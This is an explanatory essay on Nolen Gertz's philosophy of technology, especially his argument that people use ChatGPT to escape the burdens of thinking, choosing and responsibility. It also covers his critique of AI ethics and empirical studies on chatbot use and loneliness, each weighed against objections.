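# Nolen Gertz on ChatGPT and generative AI as an escape from human responsibility

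## Who Nolen Gertz is and what he means by nihilism

Nolen Gertz is a philosopher of technology and an associate professor of applied philosophy at the University of Twente, in the Dutch city of Enschede. He mainly argues that digital technology attracts people partly because of what it lets them avoid. Since 2023 he has applied this claim to generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request. He argues that thinking, choosing and dealing with other people are burdens, and that people welcome a machine that takes over some of them. He calls this wish to escape nihilism, in a sense he takes from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). The University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give Studium Generale lecture on AI* (2026), a notice for an October 2026 lecture, summarizes the idea that AI may be so attractive because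 it spares people deep existential questions, while leaving them with less meaningful lives.

Gertz worked on the ethics of war before he turned to technology. According to his research profile at the University of Twente, he received his doctorate from the New School for Social Research in 2012 with a dissertation against just war theory, the tradition that sets moral conditions on going to war and on fighting it. He argued that applying common morality to war, as the theory does, is unrealistic and adds to the suffering of combatants. The dissertation became his first book, *The Philosophy of War and Exile* (2014).

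Gertz then published two books on nihilism. *Nihilism and Technology* (2018) has nine chapters, most named with puns on Nietzsche, the last being "Google is Dead". *Nihilism* (2019) is a short introduction to the concept in MIT Press's Essential Knowledge series. An updated edition of *Nihilism and Technology* (2024) appeared in June with a tenth chapter, "The AI Christ". According to the publisher's description on the ebook service Perlego, the book explains "why AI doesn't exist, why ChatGPT shouldn't exist", and why nihilism cannot solve climate change. The publisher adds that looking to superhuman beings for rescue is nothing new.

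His next book, *Cyber Cinema*, is about how films have shaped ideas about technology. The University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give talk in Lisbon on technology* (2026) includes one of his examples, *The Colossus of New York* (1958), in which a brain surgeon tries to save his son by moving the son's brain into a robot. Gertz thinks such films taught audiences to see death as a "problem" for technology to solve.

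### Nihilism as evasion

In The Irish Times' *Why Nietzsche wouldn't go near social media*, an interview about the 2019 book, Gertz finds it useful to define nihilism as "a sort of evasiveness", an attempt to avoid certain aspects of reality. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a nihilist is someone who doesn't care. It also differs from the more exact positions that philosophers have called nihilism, which Gertz lists: that there is no real knowledge, that there is no right or wrong, that the universe has no meaning, and that life has none.

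Gertz's usage broadens the term considerably. Publishers Weekly's review *Nihilism* reports that he finds more nihilism than one would expect in optimism, idealism and sympathy, since each can be a way to avoid looking at how things are. He is also wary of defining the word. John Mullen (2019), in his review *Nihilism*, looked for a definition in the book's glossary and found a joke about readers who want complicated ideas reduced to a single sentence.

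In a passage that James Poulos (2019) quotes in *Netflix and Nil*, Gertz says that online activities can be nihilistic even when people find them meaningful, and may even be happy doing them. He thinks people look for a source of meaning outside their own lives and so fail to live them. A satisfied ChatGPT user is therefore not a counterexample to his view. But if neither happiness nor a sense of purpose counts against a diagnosis of nihilism, the diagnosis needs some independent sign that the person is avoiding something.

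In a parable from *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche has a madman run into a marketplace looking for God and tell the laughing crowd that they and he have killed him. Mullen explains the "death of God" as the slow fading of the whole Christian scheme by which Europeans had judged and organised their lives, while its rituals carried on and nothing had yet replaced it.

People can respond to such a loss in two ways. Passive nihilists cope by seeking comfort, distraction or someone else to decide for them, and they adopt whatever values are available, whether Christian or consumerist. Active nihilists challenge inherited values to make room for new ones. Gertz favours active nihilism, but he told The Irish Times that passive nihilism is hard to leave because people "tear down a church and then just build a new one". For example, after users began posting under the hashtag "Delete Facebook",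 writers were soon asking in articles what the new Facebook should be.

The inherited value he most wants people to question is "better". At the end of the 2018 book he writes that passive nihilism has led people to treat technologies as a way to become better humans, which mostly means more productive ones, but they never improve enough to be satisfied. He hopes this frustration will eventually push them to ask whether they know what "better" means, which would turn passive nihilism into active nihilism. He offers this as a possibility, and it is hard to see what in the argument makes it likely.

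The legal philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *Does Technology Induce Nihilism?*, doubts that the position is nihilist. He separates metaphysical nihilism, the claim that nothing really has value, from practical nihilism, which is living as if nothing had. Gertz writes about the practical kind but seems to take the metaphysical kind for granted. Danaher asks on what grounds anyone could then prefer active nihilism to passive, and why Gertz would argue for it if it is only a preference. Danaher accepts a plainer version, on which technology encourages people to absorb values instead of examining them, but he thinks other writers had already made that case. Danaher seems right, but his criticism does little to weaken Gertz's argument about AI, because someone who believes in objective values can still object to people adopting theirs without examining them.

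### Five ways of coping

Nietzsche blamed the ascetic priests, his name for clergy who taught self-denial, for keeping people passive. They offered five ways of living with suffering: self-hypnosis, mechanical activity, petty pleasures, herd instinct and orgies of feeling. Gertz reports that Nietzsche compared these priests to bad doctors. Their remedies kept society from destroying itself but made the underlying nihilism worse.

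In *Nihilism and Technology*, Gertz argues that the technology industry has taken over the priests' role. John Sullins, in his review, also titled *Nihilism and Technology*, explains that technologists sell apps by pointing out human weaknesses, which people come to loathe in themselves, and then promising that an app will transcend them. Users are victims, but they are also complicit, since the apps cater to a wish they already had. Gertz gives each of the five remedies a digital counterpart.

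Self-hypnosis dulls a person's feeling of being alive. People once used drink and medication for this, and now they use technology, which Gertz calls "techno-hypnosis". His usual example is Netflix. He describes a day that begins and ends with the television on, while screens on the bus, in the mall and on the wrist fill any silence in between.

Mechanical activity gives relief because someone else, traditionally a boss, has decided what to do next. In "data-driven activity", people follow the data from a device instead, as when a Fitbit wearer goes for a walk because the step count is low.

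Petty pleasures are small kindnesses that make the giver feel good. The traditional example is charity work. Under "pleasure economics," Gertz discusses Kickstarter, which lets people of ordinary means look over a crowd of petitioners and pick the worthy ones, a pleasure once limited to rich patrons. He also includes the dating app Tinder. He suspects its users care less about meeting anyone than about swiping, which lets them judge one stranger after another.

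Herd instinct is the comfort of being with as many people as possible and doing what they do. "Herd networking" is the version on Facebook, which Jon Greenaway (2018), in his review *Nihilism and Technology*, describes as a platform you can hate but never leave.

Finally, orgies of feeling are outbursts of shared emotion, joyful or hateful, such as those at a football match. Gertz calls the online form "orgies of clicking", and his example is people logging into Twitter to find out who they get to attack that day.

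Danaher once defended a similar view but now worries less about screens. He doubts that anyone can fully escape reality, since real things happen to people in virtual environments too. He also thinks the harm depends on how passive the activity is. A life of nothing but television might be bad, but certain video games can train skill and even moral agency. Gertz built his scheme four years before ChatGPT came out, but Danaher's test also applies to chatbots, since people may use them either to avoid an argument or to have one.

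### The relation between nihilism and technology

Gertz draws on three philosophers of technology to describe the connection between devices and nihilism. He does not say that devices cause nihilism in people who were free of it.

Martin Heidegger held that modern technology makes everything, including human beings, look like a resource for use. Gertz accepts this criticism but finds Heidegger's response, which was to expect people to recover meaning through thinking, far too passive. He also complains that Heidegger "ends up blaming the external influence of technology" for humanity's failures. Blaming technology is itself rather evasive by Gertz's own definition. Gertz takes the idea of technique, the pursuit of the greatest efficiency in every human activity, from the French thinker Jacques Ellul. Heidegger and Ellul both saw technology as a force that resists human control.

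The American philosopher Don Ihde gives Gertz a way to share their worries without their fatalism. Ihde's approach, postphenomenology, studies the relations between people and the particular things they use, rather than technology in general. People and their tools shape each other, so users have some say in how the relation goes.

Gertz adds a "nihilism relation" to Ihde's relations. In this relation, a person relates to a technology as if no other way of living were possible. As Greenaway describes it, users put up with boredom and frustration to stay informed and connected, and hope that next year's model will finally make it worthwhile. Meanwhile, they hand over responsibility. Gertz gives an example from ordinary speech, in which people say "I can't believe I spent all day on the computer" without saying that they are refusing to take responsibility for having done so.

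The relation also reinforces itself. Mullen illustrates this with the smartphone, an example from Gertz's 2019 book. The phone lets its owner reach almost anyone at any time. With use, the owner comes to need the contact and ends up afraid of being alone, which makes the phone harder to put away.

Sullins, who teaches at Sonoma State University, did not see why Gertz felt bound to Nietzsche's concept of nihilism when he could have developed one better suited to the present. He thought Gertz had tried to use Nietzsche's ideas everywhere, even where they may not readily apply. He also worried that the book would give newcomers a skewed picture of Nietzsche because it makes little use of the scholarship on him.

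Sullins then partly answers his own criticism. He says Nietzsche is among the best philosophers to interpret loosely, because he rebelled against received meanings and set traps for his readers, so insisting on one true interpretation of him would miss the point. Gertz also deals with the primary texts and offers his own reading of them. Sullins concludes that even readers who do not find Nietzsche's nihilism in modern technology may agree that some form of nihilism is present there.

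That reply defends the liberties Gertz takes with Nietzsche much better than those he takes with his examples. Sullins lists Amazon warehouse workers and Uber drivers alongside people with fitness trackers as examples of data-driven activity. But a warehouse worker follows the software's instructions for the wage, and calling this an escape from the burden of choosing is a stretch. Many Kickstarter backers presumably just want the product. Danaher mentions that Gertz gives statistics on how much time people spend watching video, but these can't show whether the viewers were fleeing their thoughts or enjoying a good series. Gertz's scheme works best as a list of motives to look for. Establishing whether a particular user has one of them requires evidence about that user, however reliable or unreliable a guide Nietzsche is.

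Poulos objects to how the comparison portrays Christianity. He argues that Gertz follows Nietzsche in treating all of Christianity as hostile to the body and to this world, whereas strong Christian traditions, including Thomas Aquinas's, held soul and body together. If he is right, the ascetic priests poorly represent Christianity, though they could still resemble Silicon Valley.

### Gertz on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

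- 2023: *ChatGPT: the route to loneliness?*, an essay for the website iai.tv on why people want to talk to a machine.
- 2023: "More than Machines?", an essay on Ellul and AI for the magazine *Commonweal*, which the University of Twente lists among his publications.
- June 2024: the updated edition of *Nihilism and Technology*, with the chapter "The AI Christ".
- March 2025: *Why AI Ethics is Unethical* (2025), a keynote to mental health and neuroscience researchers in Maastricht.
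- 19 November 2025: a keynote with the same title in Utrecht, for doctoral students in ethics at the Dutch technical universities; the programme is in the University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give keynote on AI ethics* (2025).
- 2026: "AI and the machinization of humans: an escape from the burdens of existence", a paper with S. Beerends and Ciano Aydin in the journal *AI and Ethics*, also on the University of Twente list. Machinization is the process by which people come to think, create and decide more like machines.
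- 22–23 October 2026: a keynote at the first FrankenstAIn Conference, on the philosophy of AI and technology, in Ingolstadt, where Mary Shelley set *Frankenstein*; the source is the University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give keynote at Frankenstein and AI* (2026).
- 27 October 2026: "Irresistible Artificial Intelligence", a public lecture at Wageningen University, which the University of Twente announced with a question about how AI will change what it means to be a student or an academic.

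## Why Gertz sees reliance on ChatGPT as an escape

Gertz gives two explanations of why people hand over writing, thinking and deciding to AI. In "More than Machines?", a 2023 essay for the American magazine Commonweal, he blames a culture that values efficiency above everything else. In a 2026 paper with two colleagues, he adds that people want relief from the burden of deciding who they are. Both explanations could be true, but only the second would make reliance on ChatGPT an escape, and it is harder to support.

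### Technique and the Hollywood writers

The Commonweal essay applies the ideas of Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) to ChatGPT. In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul used "technique" to mean all the rational methods that have reached "absolute efficiency" for their time, in "every field of human activity". The term covers much more than machinery, since painters, chefs and comedians all have techniques, which once served quite different goals. Ellul thought modern people had stopped asking why they do things and looked only for the most efficient way to do them.

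Gertz's argument from technique to AI runs roughly as follows:

1. People come to treat an activity as a task, which matters only for its result.
2. They judge tasks by efficiency, until "good" means little more than "efficient".
3. Machines do a task in the least time and with the least effort, so a machine starts to look like the better choice for almost anything.
4. People try to define themselves by what machines can't do, such as thinking, feeling and creating. But they see these as tasks too, and so expect machines to take them over eventually.
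5. By this standard, human beings look like an inferior kind of machine.

Gertz's main example is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. The Writers Guild of America voted to strike partly because studios wouldn't negotiate limits on using AI to write scripts. Gertz describes a studio that replaces a room full of writers with one person who prompts ChatGPT and edits the output. Such a studio treats the script as a product and judges writers by how efficiently they produce profitable work, so a faster program looks like the better writer. The one remaining writer looks after the machine, which fits Ellul's observation that machines seldom free people from work because they break down and need tending. Gertz thinks audiences would lose as well. They already complain that films and shows are formulaic, and a program would only rearrange pieces of old ones.

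Gertz argues that using a tool changes the user, so he disagrees with the common view that AI, like any tool, is good or bad only in how people use it. Operating a drone, like holding a gun, is likely to alter how a person sees the world and what that person then intends to do, and he therefore rejects the slogan "Drones for Good". He also thinks the debate over whether machines can really think comes too late, because anyone who regards thinking as a way of getting a task done has already conceded that machines can do it. He would rather ask whether current "human values" fit our humanity than whether AI fits those values.

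The argument is convincing about studios but much less so about people in general. Computers have played better chess than any human since the 1990s, yet people still play because they enjoy it. They also cook, sing and take long walks for enjoyment. Gertz could reply, correctly, that people have not yet turned these activities into tasks, but then technique has a weaker hold than Ellul's "every field of human activity" suggests. People also often care about both an activity and its result, as when a scientist wants a cure and enjoys looking for it.

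Gertz thinks people can escape technique. He rejects the common view, which he associates with the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, that Ellul was a determinist who left no room for human choice. Gertz argues that Ellul was pessimistic precisely because he saw that human decisions drive technology. Ellul could imagine three ways out: a nuclear war, an act of God, or people becoming aware of the world they have made. Gertz puts his hope in the last of these, and ends by urging readers to read Ellul rather than ask ChatGPT for a summary.

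### The burdens of existence

Cultural sociologist Siri Beerends is the lead author of the 2026 paper *AI and the machinization of humans*, written with Gertz and Ciano Aydin. Her doctoral research at Twente is about how AI narrows the distance between humans and machines because people are becoming more machine-like, according to PublicSpaces' profile *Siri Beerends*. The paper makes the same point and argues that people overlook this change because the AI field has redefined human beings in mechanical terms while failing to create human-like intelligence.

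The authors discuss three examples: computation replacing human thought, computation subjugating art and culture, and passive decisions driven by statistics replacing active ones. All three predate ChatGPT, and the authors take their history from two critics of technology. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, later warned against handing human judgment to computers. Lewis Mumford, a historian, described whole societies organised like machines, with people as the parts.

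This kind of history explains how people came to resemble machines. To explain why they would welcome it, the three authors turn to Nietzsche, the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. The "burdens of existence" in the paper's subtitle are having to determine who one is and having to do so without knowing what it means to be human. Nietzsche called man the animal whose nature is not yet fixed. Sartre held that people can't avoid choosing, and that they deceive themselves so they don't have to admit it. Lacan thought people don't know what they desire and look to others to tell them. Religion used to ease this uncertainty by giving people a fixed account of human nature and letting them pass responsibility for who they are to a higher power. The authors suggest that AI now "seems to take on a similar role", and they argue that using it this way is undesirable.

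This comparison works best for decisions. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband and follows its advice has handed over the choice, much as she might once have left it to a priest. The comparison works less well for art, since someone who asks for a picture of a castle probably just wants the picture. Religion also made demands on believers whether they liked them or not, but a chatbot user can rephrase the question until they get an answer they prefer. Anyone who does this is still choosing, though perhaps without noticing.

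Gertz had already written about a larger-scale evasion of responsibility in "Posthumanism's Revolt Against Responsibility", his response to Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, which Commonweal published in November 2023. Kirsch describes two groups who welcome the end of human dominance on Earth. "Anthropocene antihumanists" think humanity has wrecked the planet and can atone only by dying out. Transhumanists want technology to replace humans with a superior species. Kirsch is interested in whether such ideas will catch on, and Gertz complains that Kirsch makes them look more convincing than they are.

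Gertz objects that antihumanists blame everyone for what particular corporations and governments did, and "to see everyone as responsible is to see no one as responsible." He prefers the term "Capitalocene", which he takes from Jason W. Moore, Donna Haraway and others, to "Anthropocene", the age of humanity. Transhumanists make the heads of technology companies look like saviours from a crisis those companies helped to cause. Virtual beings would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Gertz therefore sees welcoming extinction as a revolt against responsibility as well as against humanity.

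This criticism is persuasive, and part of it counts against his own essay on Ellul. There he writes that "we" value efficiency above all else and that today's human values gave rise to AI. But particular companies built ChatGPT, and particular studios wanted to use it. If blaming humanity for climate change excuses the parties responsible, blaming humanity's love of efficiency for AI presumably does too. The word "responsibility" also changes meaning between the essays. Oil companies and governments are responsible for harm to others, whereas the person who asks ChatGPT for advice is avoiding responsibility for her own life.

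### Whether efficiency implies escape

Suppose a manager has ChatGPT write up the minutes of a meeting because this takes one minute instead of thirty. Technique completely explains her choice, and nothing about it suggests that she was fleeing from anything. The better efficiency explains what people do with AI, the less reason there is to look for a hidden motive. The claim that technique makes delegation seem rational therefore doesn't directly support the claim that people want to escape, and may even weaken it.

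Gertz's own example shows the problem. The studios wanted to delegate writing to AI to save money. AI would have relieved the writers of the burden of creating, but they went on strike to keep that work and their pay.

Gertz could connect the claims through Ellul's point that asking "how" displaces asking "why". Someone who would rather not ask why she does her job may be glad to live in a culture where people only ask how fast she does it. Efficiency would then give her a respectable excuse for avoiding the question. That seems true of some people some of the time, but it is an extra premise that Gertz does not argue for in the essay on Ellul. Nietzsche, Sartre and Lacan do offer reasons to think people dread freedom, but that doesn't show that people use ChatGPT because of this dread.

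People who use ChatGPT for efficiency should behave differently from people who use it to escape responsibility. The first group will hand over whatever takes longest and keep the choices they care about, while the second will hand over the choices that weigh on them, even when choosing would take almost no time. Asking ChatGPT to pick between two job offers saves very little effort, so a habit of doing this would be much better evidence for Gertz's view than using it to draft meeting minutes, however often.

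People can also delegate work without giving up responsibility for it. In *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, Justin Weinberg (2026) discusses a "simple principle" from Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton, that writers may have a language model do whatever they may acceptably ask a human to do, other things equal. Under this principle, writers may not pass off an article by ChatGPT as their own, since they may not take credit for someone else's work. They may use a model for ancillary jobs, such as transcribing interviews, suggesting cuts, checking facts and raising objections to a thesis. Van Oosterum adds that the author stays responsible for the result, just as an author can't blame a human assistant for a published error.

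Weinberg tightens this into a rule for professional writing: a writer may have AI perform a task if and only if the writer may have a human perform it. He adds that permissibility is not the only morally relevant feature of an act, so Gertz could still object to a permitted use. A writer might take responsibility for every word of a column and still have stopped thinking of objections herself. Few writers ever had a human assistant available at any hour for almost no money, so a rule that did little harm with human helpers could permit much more delegation now. Still, van Oosterum's principle shows that delegating a task doesn't have to mean evading responsibility. A writer who asks for objections to her own thesis wants to be challenged, which is close to the opposite of what Gertz describes.

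James Poulos agrees with Gertz that people use technology to get away from themselves. In his review of the 2018 book, he says Gertz leaves readers little room to disagree about online habits. He thinks Gertz should go further, because technology lets people escape their humanity without having to believe in anything, which in his view makes it far more effectively nihilistic than Christianity. He disagrees with Gertz about the cure. Gertz wants people to question technology more critically, while Poulos thinks biblical faith will bring about what Gertz hopes for.

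Beerends, Gertz and Aydin would be unlikely to accept this, since they count religion among the older ways of handing over responsibility, and it offers little to a reader without faith. But Poulos has found a real gap, because people who learn to ask what "better" means still need some way of answering, and Gertz says more about asking the question than answering it. Poulos's forecast was less successful. In 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT came out, he thought online make-believe was already losing its hold and that its early success was starting to look like "a last gasp".

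### Talking to a machine

In his 2023 essay on loneliness, Gertz discusses people who use ChatGPT mainly for conversation rather than efficiency. He finds their wish to talk to a machine disturbing but understandable, and interprets it in two ways.

Gertz considers two reasons people might prefer talking to a chatbot over a person. They may want a monologue, and other people talk back. Gertz compares this to playing catch with a brick wall, where the ball returns but nobody threw it. Or they may want to confess without being judged. They feel less shame in front of a chatbot, as they do with a cat or a baby, so they can say things they would hide from another person. Gertz allows that such a conversation could take people outside their own experience as much as one with a human does, or more, because humans are often too polite to be frank.

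Only the monologue is clearly an escape in Gertz's sense. A man who tells a chatbot about his drinking because he is ashamed to tell his wife is avoiding her reaction, but he may be facing the drinking for the first time. Whether this counts as evasion depends largely on what he does next.

Neither reading describes most of what people do with ChatGPT. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorts conversations by the role users give the system. When they treated it as an assistant, about 11.3% of conversations were for drafting emails, 11% for languages, 9% for making art and 6.9% for job searches. They treated it as a companion less often, though this use grew gradually over the period. Many of the companion conversations were about mental health. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Writing was the largest topic, at 33.2%, and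 70.55% of writing conversations were for work.

These numbers fit the efficiency explanation well, but they measure topics rather than motives. A tenant who has ChatGPT write to his landlord may want to save ten minutes, or he may dread dealing with the landlord. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, makes the related point that how people use a chatbot matters as much as what they ask about. Its participants all did paid online micro-work and two thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries or the world.

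People may also misjudge or understate their own reasons. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of people who use companion chatbots, only 11.8% chose companionship when they had to pick one main reason for using them. Yet 46.8% of the others used the language of companionship to describe their relationship with the chatbot. Among participants who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. A single conversation is weak evidence, and these findings may not apply to someone who uses ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet. They do give Gertz a reason to doubt users' own explanations, but they don't show that users are avoiding other people, since some may be lonely and have no one to avoid.

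### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Gertz's worry about loneliness has better support than his account of motives. The best evidence is a randomized trial in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). The researchers recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States and assigned them to give up AI for either two weeks or, as a control, one day. Because both groups abstained, participants were less likely to report what they thought the researchers wanted, and dropout rates were less likely to differ greatly between the groups. The trial found that giving up AI made people less lonely and led them to spend more time with others.

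Most of these people had not been using ChatGPT for companionship. About a fifth (126 participants) said they had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that general-purpose assistants may displace human contact even when people use them only for practical tasks. For example, an office worker who asks ChatGPT about a formula no longer asks the colleague at the next desk.

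If that is right, Gertz was right to ask whether ChatGPT leads to loneliness, but it may do so without any wish to escape. People could become lonelier simply because asking a machine is convenient. Gertz might reply that not having to deal with the colleague is part of the convenience, and the trial can't rule this out. Participants also inevitably knew they were giving up AI, and some may have made plans to fill the time.

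The evidence on companion chatbots is more mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less interaction with humans and, through that, to lower well-being. But people who see few others also have more reason to look for an artificial friend, so the causation could run in either direction.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily chats had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships among the 183 participants. People with a stronger desire to connect tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their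 dealings with other people.

A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. People often play word games alone, so the comparison shows that Replika was no worse than another solitary activity, but it might still be worse than seeing friends. The trial also can't show why people choose to use a chatbot, since the researchers decided who would use one. It does count somewhat against the idea that companion chatbots are especially hard to resist, because the researchers found at a follow-up four weeks later that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

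## Why Gertz says AI ethics avoids the main question

Gertz thinks that people who study the ethics of AI are also avoiding the decision of whether to have AI at all. He argued this in a March 2025 talk in Maastricht, "Why AI Ethics is Unethical". In his abstract on the Research Dag 2025 website, he says the spread of AI has led to a surge in AI ethics papers, regulations and degree programmes. The field starts from the idea that AI is here, so we ought to make it as ethical as possible. He concedes that this opens up new research and, "more importantly", new grant funding.

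Gertz calls AI ethics "unethical" in the sense that it is "not being ethics", rather than that it is wicked. He argues that the field can't be genuinely critical because it starts by accepting the adoption of AI. He wants ethicists to ask whether AI is itself a benefit or a risk, for whom, who gets to decide, and what people mean by "AI". Above all, he wants to know why people take its adoption for granted before they have answers.

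Gertz gave four examples of the pattern in his slides. AI is an existential threat, so we need to control it. It could harm human agency and leave people less skilled, so we need to make sure it benefits humanity. It is destroying the planet, so we need to limit the destruction. It has taken over our lives, so we can only decide how best to use it. Each of these alarming premises could equally support the conclusion that people should stop, but Gertz says the field never draws it.

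Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, told a story that fits this complaint. According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a University of St Andrews lecture on his 1976 book of the same name, some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't think a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

Still, describing AI ethics as "not being ethics" goes too far. A nurse who runs a needle exchange assumes that some people will inject drugs and asks how to keep them alive. That is an urgent moral question, and so is how to fix a hiring program that turns down qualified women. Gertz's criticism holds against ethicists who think these are the only questions, but not against the whole field.

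### Three moral tests for ChatGPT

Gertz applies three traditional theories to ChatGPT to show what ethicists could be asking. Aristotle's virtue ethics is about who a person should become, so Gertz asks who ChatGPT helps us become. Immanuel Kant asked whether an action is right in principle, meaning that everyone could act on the same maxim, or personal rule. John Stuart Mill asked which action has the best outcome. Gertz thinks ChatGPT fails all three tests because using it is "vicious not virtuous", not everyone could act on the maxim behind using it, and the harms outweigh the benefits.

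Kant's test is the easiest to check. Suppose a man has ChatGPT write his love letters and signs them as his own. If everyone did this, people could no longer take a love letter as a sign of love, and there would be no point in sending one, so his maxim fails. But if everyone used ChatGPT to translate menus, the translations would be just as useful. Kant's test applies to what a person is trying to do, and people use ChatGPT for too many different purposes for the test to have a single result.

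The same is true of virtue, since a habit of asking for objections to one's own views may well make a person better. Only Mill's test could condemn the product as a whole, because harms and benefits can in principle be added up. That would require an estimate of both, which Gertz doesn't offer.

### The comparison with medicine

Gertz's most original argument is about where AI ethicists got their principles. The Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, cites reports of at least 70 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other organisations. It says many organisations borrowed their approach from bioethics. The European Union's guidelines, for example, call for respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three closely match standard principles of medical ethics.

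Gertz thinks this borrowing misleads people:

1. Bioethics developed because medical practices could be dangerous but were still necessary.
2. AI is dangerous without being necessary.
3. Likening AI ethics to bioethics therefore gives the false impression that AI is as necessary as medicine.

The first step is only partly right as history. Bioethics also grew out of scandals over research that nobody needed. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for forty years and withheld treatment. Reformers responded by insisting on informed consent, which lets people refuse, and on review committees that can stop a study, rather than accepting such studies as necessary and trying to make them kinder. AI ethicists would have gained similar ways to say no if they had borrowed all of bioethics.

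The principles of AI ethics are mostly borrowed. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn calls them meaningless because they are hard to apply, isolated because the industry largely ignores ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. Gertz's complaint is different, since he would object even if every company fully followed its principles.

The second step depends on what "necessary" means, as a recent scientific use of AI shows. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables joining a group of towns. The new algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist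 Scott Aaronson (2026) says that finding such an algorithm was a huge open problem for decades, and that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it. Khanna and his co-authors wrote that their main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They then checked, simplified and clarified the work.

AI seems to have been necessary here in that people had tried for decades without it and failed, though someone might have succeeded eventually. But hardly anyone needed the algorithm. Computer scientists already had a randomized method that was just as fast, and a deterministic one that took time proportional to *n* α(*n*), where *n* is the size of the network and α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. α grows so slowly that α(*n*) stays below five for any network anyone could build.

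Medicine is necessary in a stronger sense, because people can't easily give up on staying alive and out of pain. By that standard, AI would be necessary wherever it was the only way to achieve such an end, such as finding a cure for a fatal disease that researchers could not find without it. Not everything in medicine is necessary, either. Medicine includes both insulin and facelifts, and bioethics applies to both. Gertz has a strong case that most everyday uses of ChatGPT are unnecessary, since people managed without it until late 2022, but he can't draw the same conclusion about all of AI at once.

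Gertz would probably reply that people are wrong about how they choose their ends. He thinks that because they have AI, they come to want "health" in the sense of whatever AI can supply, while believing that they wanted health first and picked AI as a means to it. Someone who buys a sleep tracker may indeed start to care more about the score than about feeling rested, but people wanted to survive cancer long before they had computers.

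### Weizenbaum, inevitability and the sham

Gertz relies heavily on Weizenbaum in the talk. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, a 1985 interview for an MIT newspaper, Diana ben-Aaron introduces him as the designer of the first computerized banking system and says he wrote his 1976 book because of how people reacted to ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation*, a journal article on Weizenbaum, describes ELIZA as relatively simple but, to many, the precursor of today's generative AI.

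Weizenbaum compared the supposed inevitability of AI to that of the atom bomb. Gertz explains that Weizenbaum found such talk suspicious because "inevitability means no responsibility". If someone is going to build a technology anyway, the reasoning goes, nobody who builds it has to answer for it. In Gertz's view, AI ethicists who treat AI as a given therefore help its makers evade responsibility, much as he thinks users evade theirs.

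The argument is good against the makers of AI, since OpenAI could have decided not to release ChatGPT. It is weaker against ethicists, because "AI is here" may simply describe the present. An ethicist who advises a hospital that bought an AI system last year has to start from that fact, though she can still tell the hospital to get rid of the system.

Gertz also says Weizenbaum warned that AI was a sham, because it didn't exist, and a scam to raise money from people who believed it did. As Gertz tells it, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that programs had become AI because people could no longer understand them. Weizenbaum answered that people claimed to have AI only because they couldn't understand their programs.

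Weizenbaum's own position was more cautious. The Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* says he thought AI might be possible but should never make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. The St Andrews lecture also says that he attacked some uses of AI but not the idea that it was possible. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*, he wrote that however much intelligence computers attained, it would always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", so he was not dismissing machine intelligence as a sham.

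The word "sham" no longer fits the belief that a program understands its users. It was fair for ELIZA, which mostly turned users' own sentences back into questions. The day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, open since the late 1970s. The proof shows that no reasonably short series of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, though one can compute the similar-looking determinant. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Both companies supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Aaronson expects many people to deny that AI did this and says he has run out of patience with them.

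Gertz could answer that by "AI" he means a machine with a mind, and that a program might prove theorems without having one. That may be true, but it makes the claim much less important, because the programs can replace a screenwriter or beat a mathematician to a proof whether or not they have minds. The word "scam" has a similar problem, since a company can exaggerate what its product does and still sell one that works. Most of these results came after the March 2025 talk, so Gertz could hardly have addressed them. He would lose little by dropping the claim, since AI can be dangerous and unnecessary without being fake.

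### Right answers reached wrongly

Near the end of the talk, Gertz turns to Weizenbaum's view that if AI did exist, people still shouldn't use it, because it would reach even the right answers in the wrong way. *Judging Computation* quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum allows that computers might make "correct" legal or psychiatric decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He saw this as an ethical issue rather than a technical one. He also distinguished deciding, a computation that someone could program, from choosing, which requires judgment.

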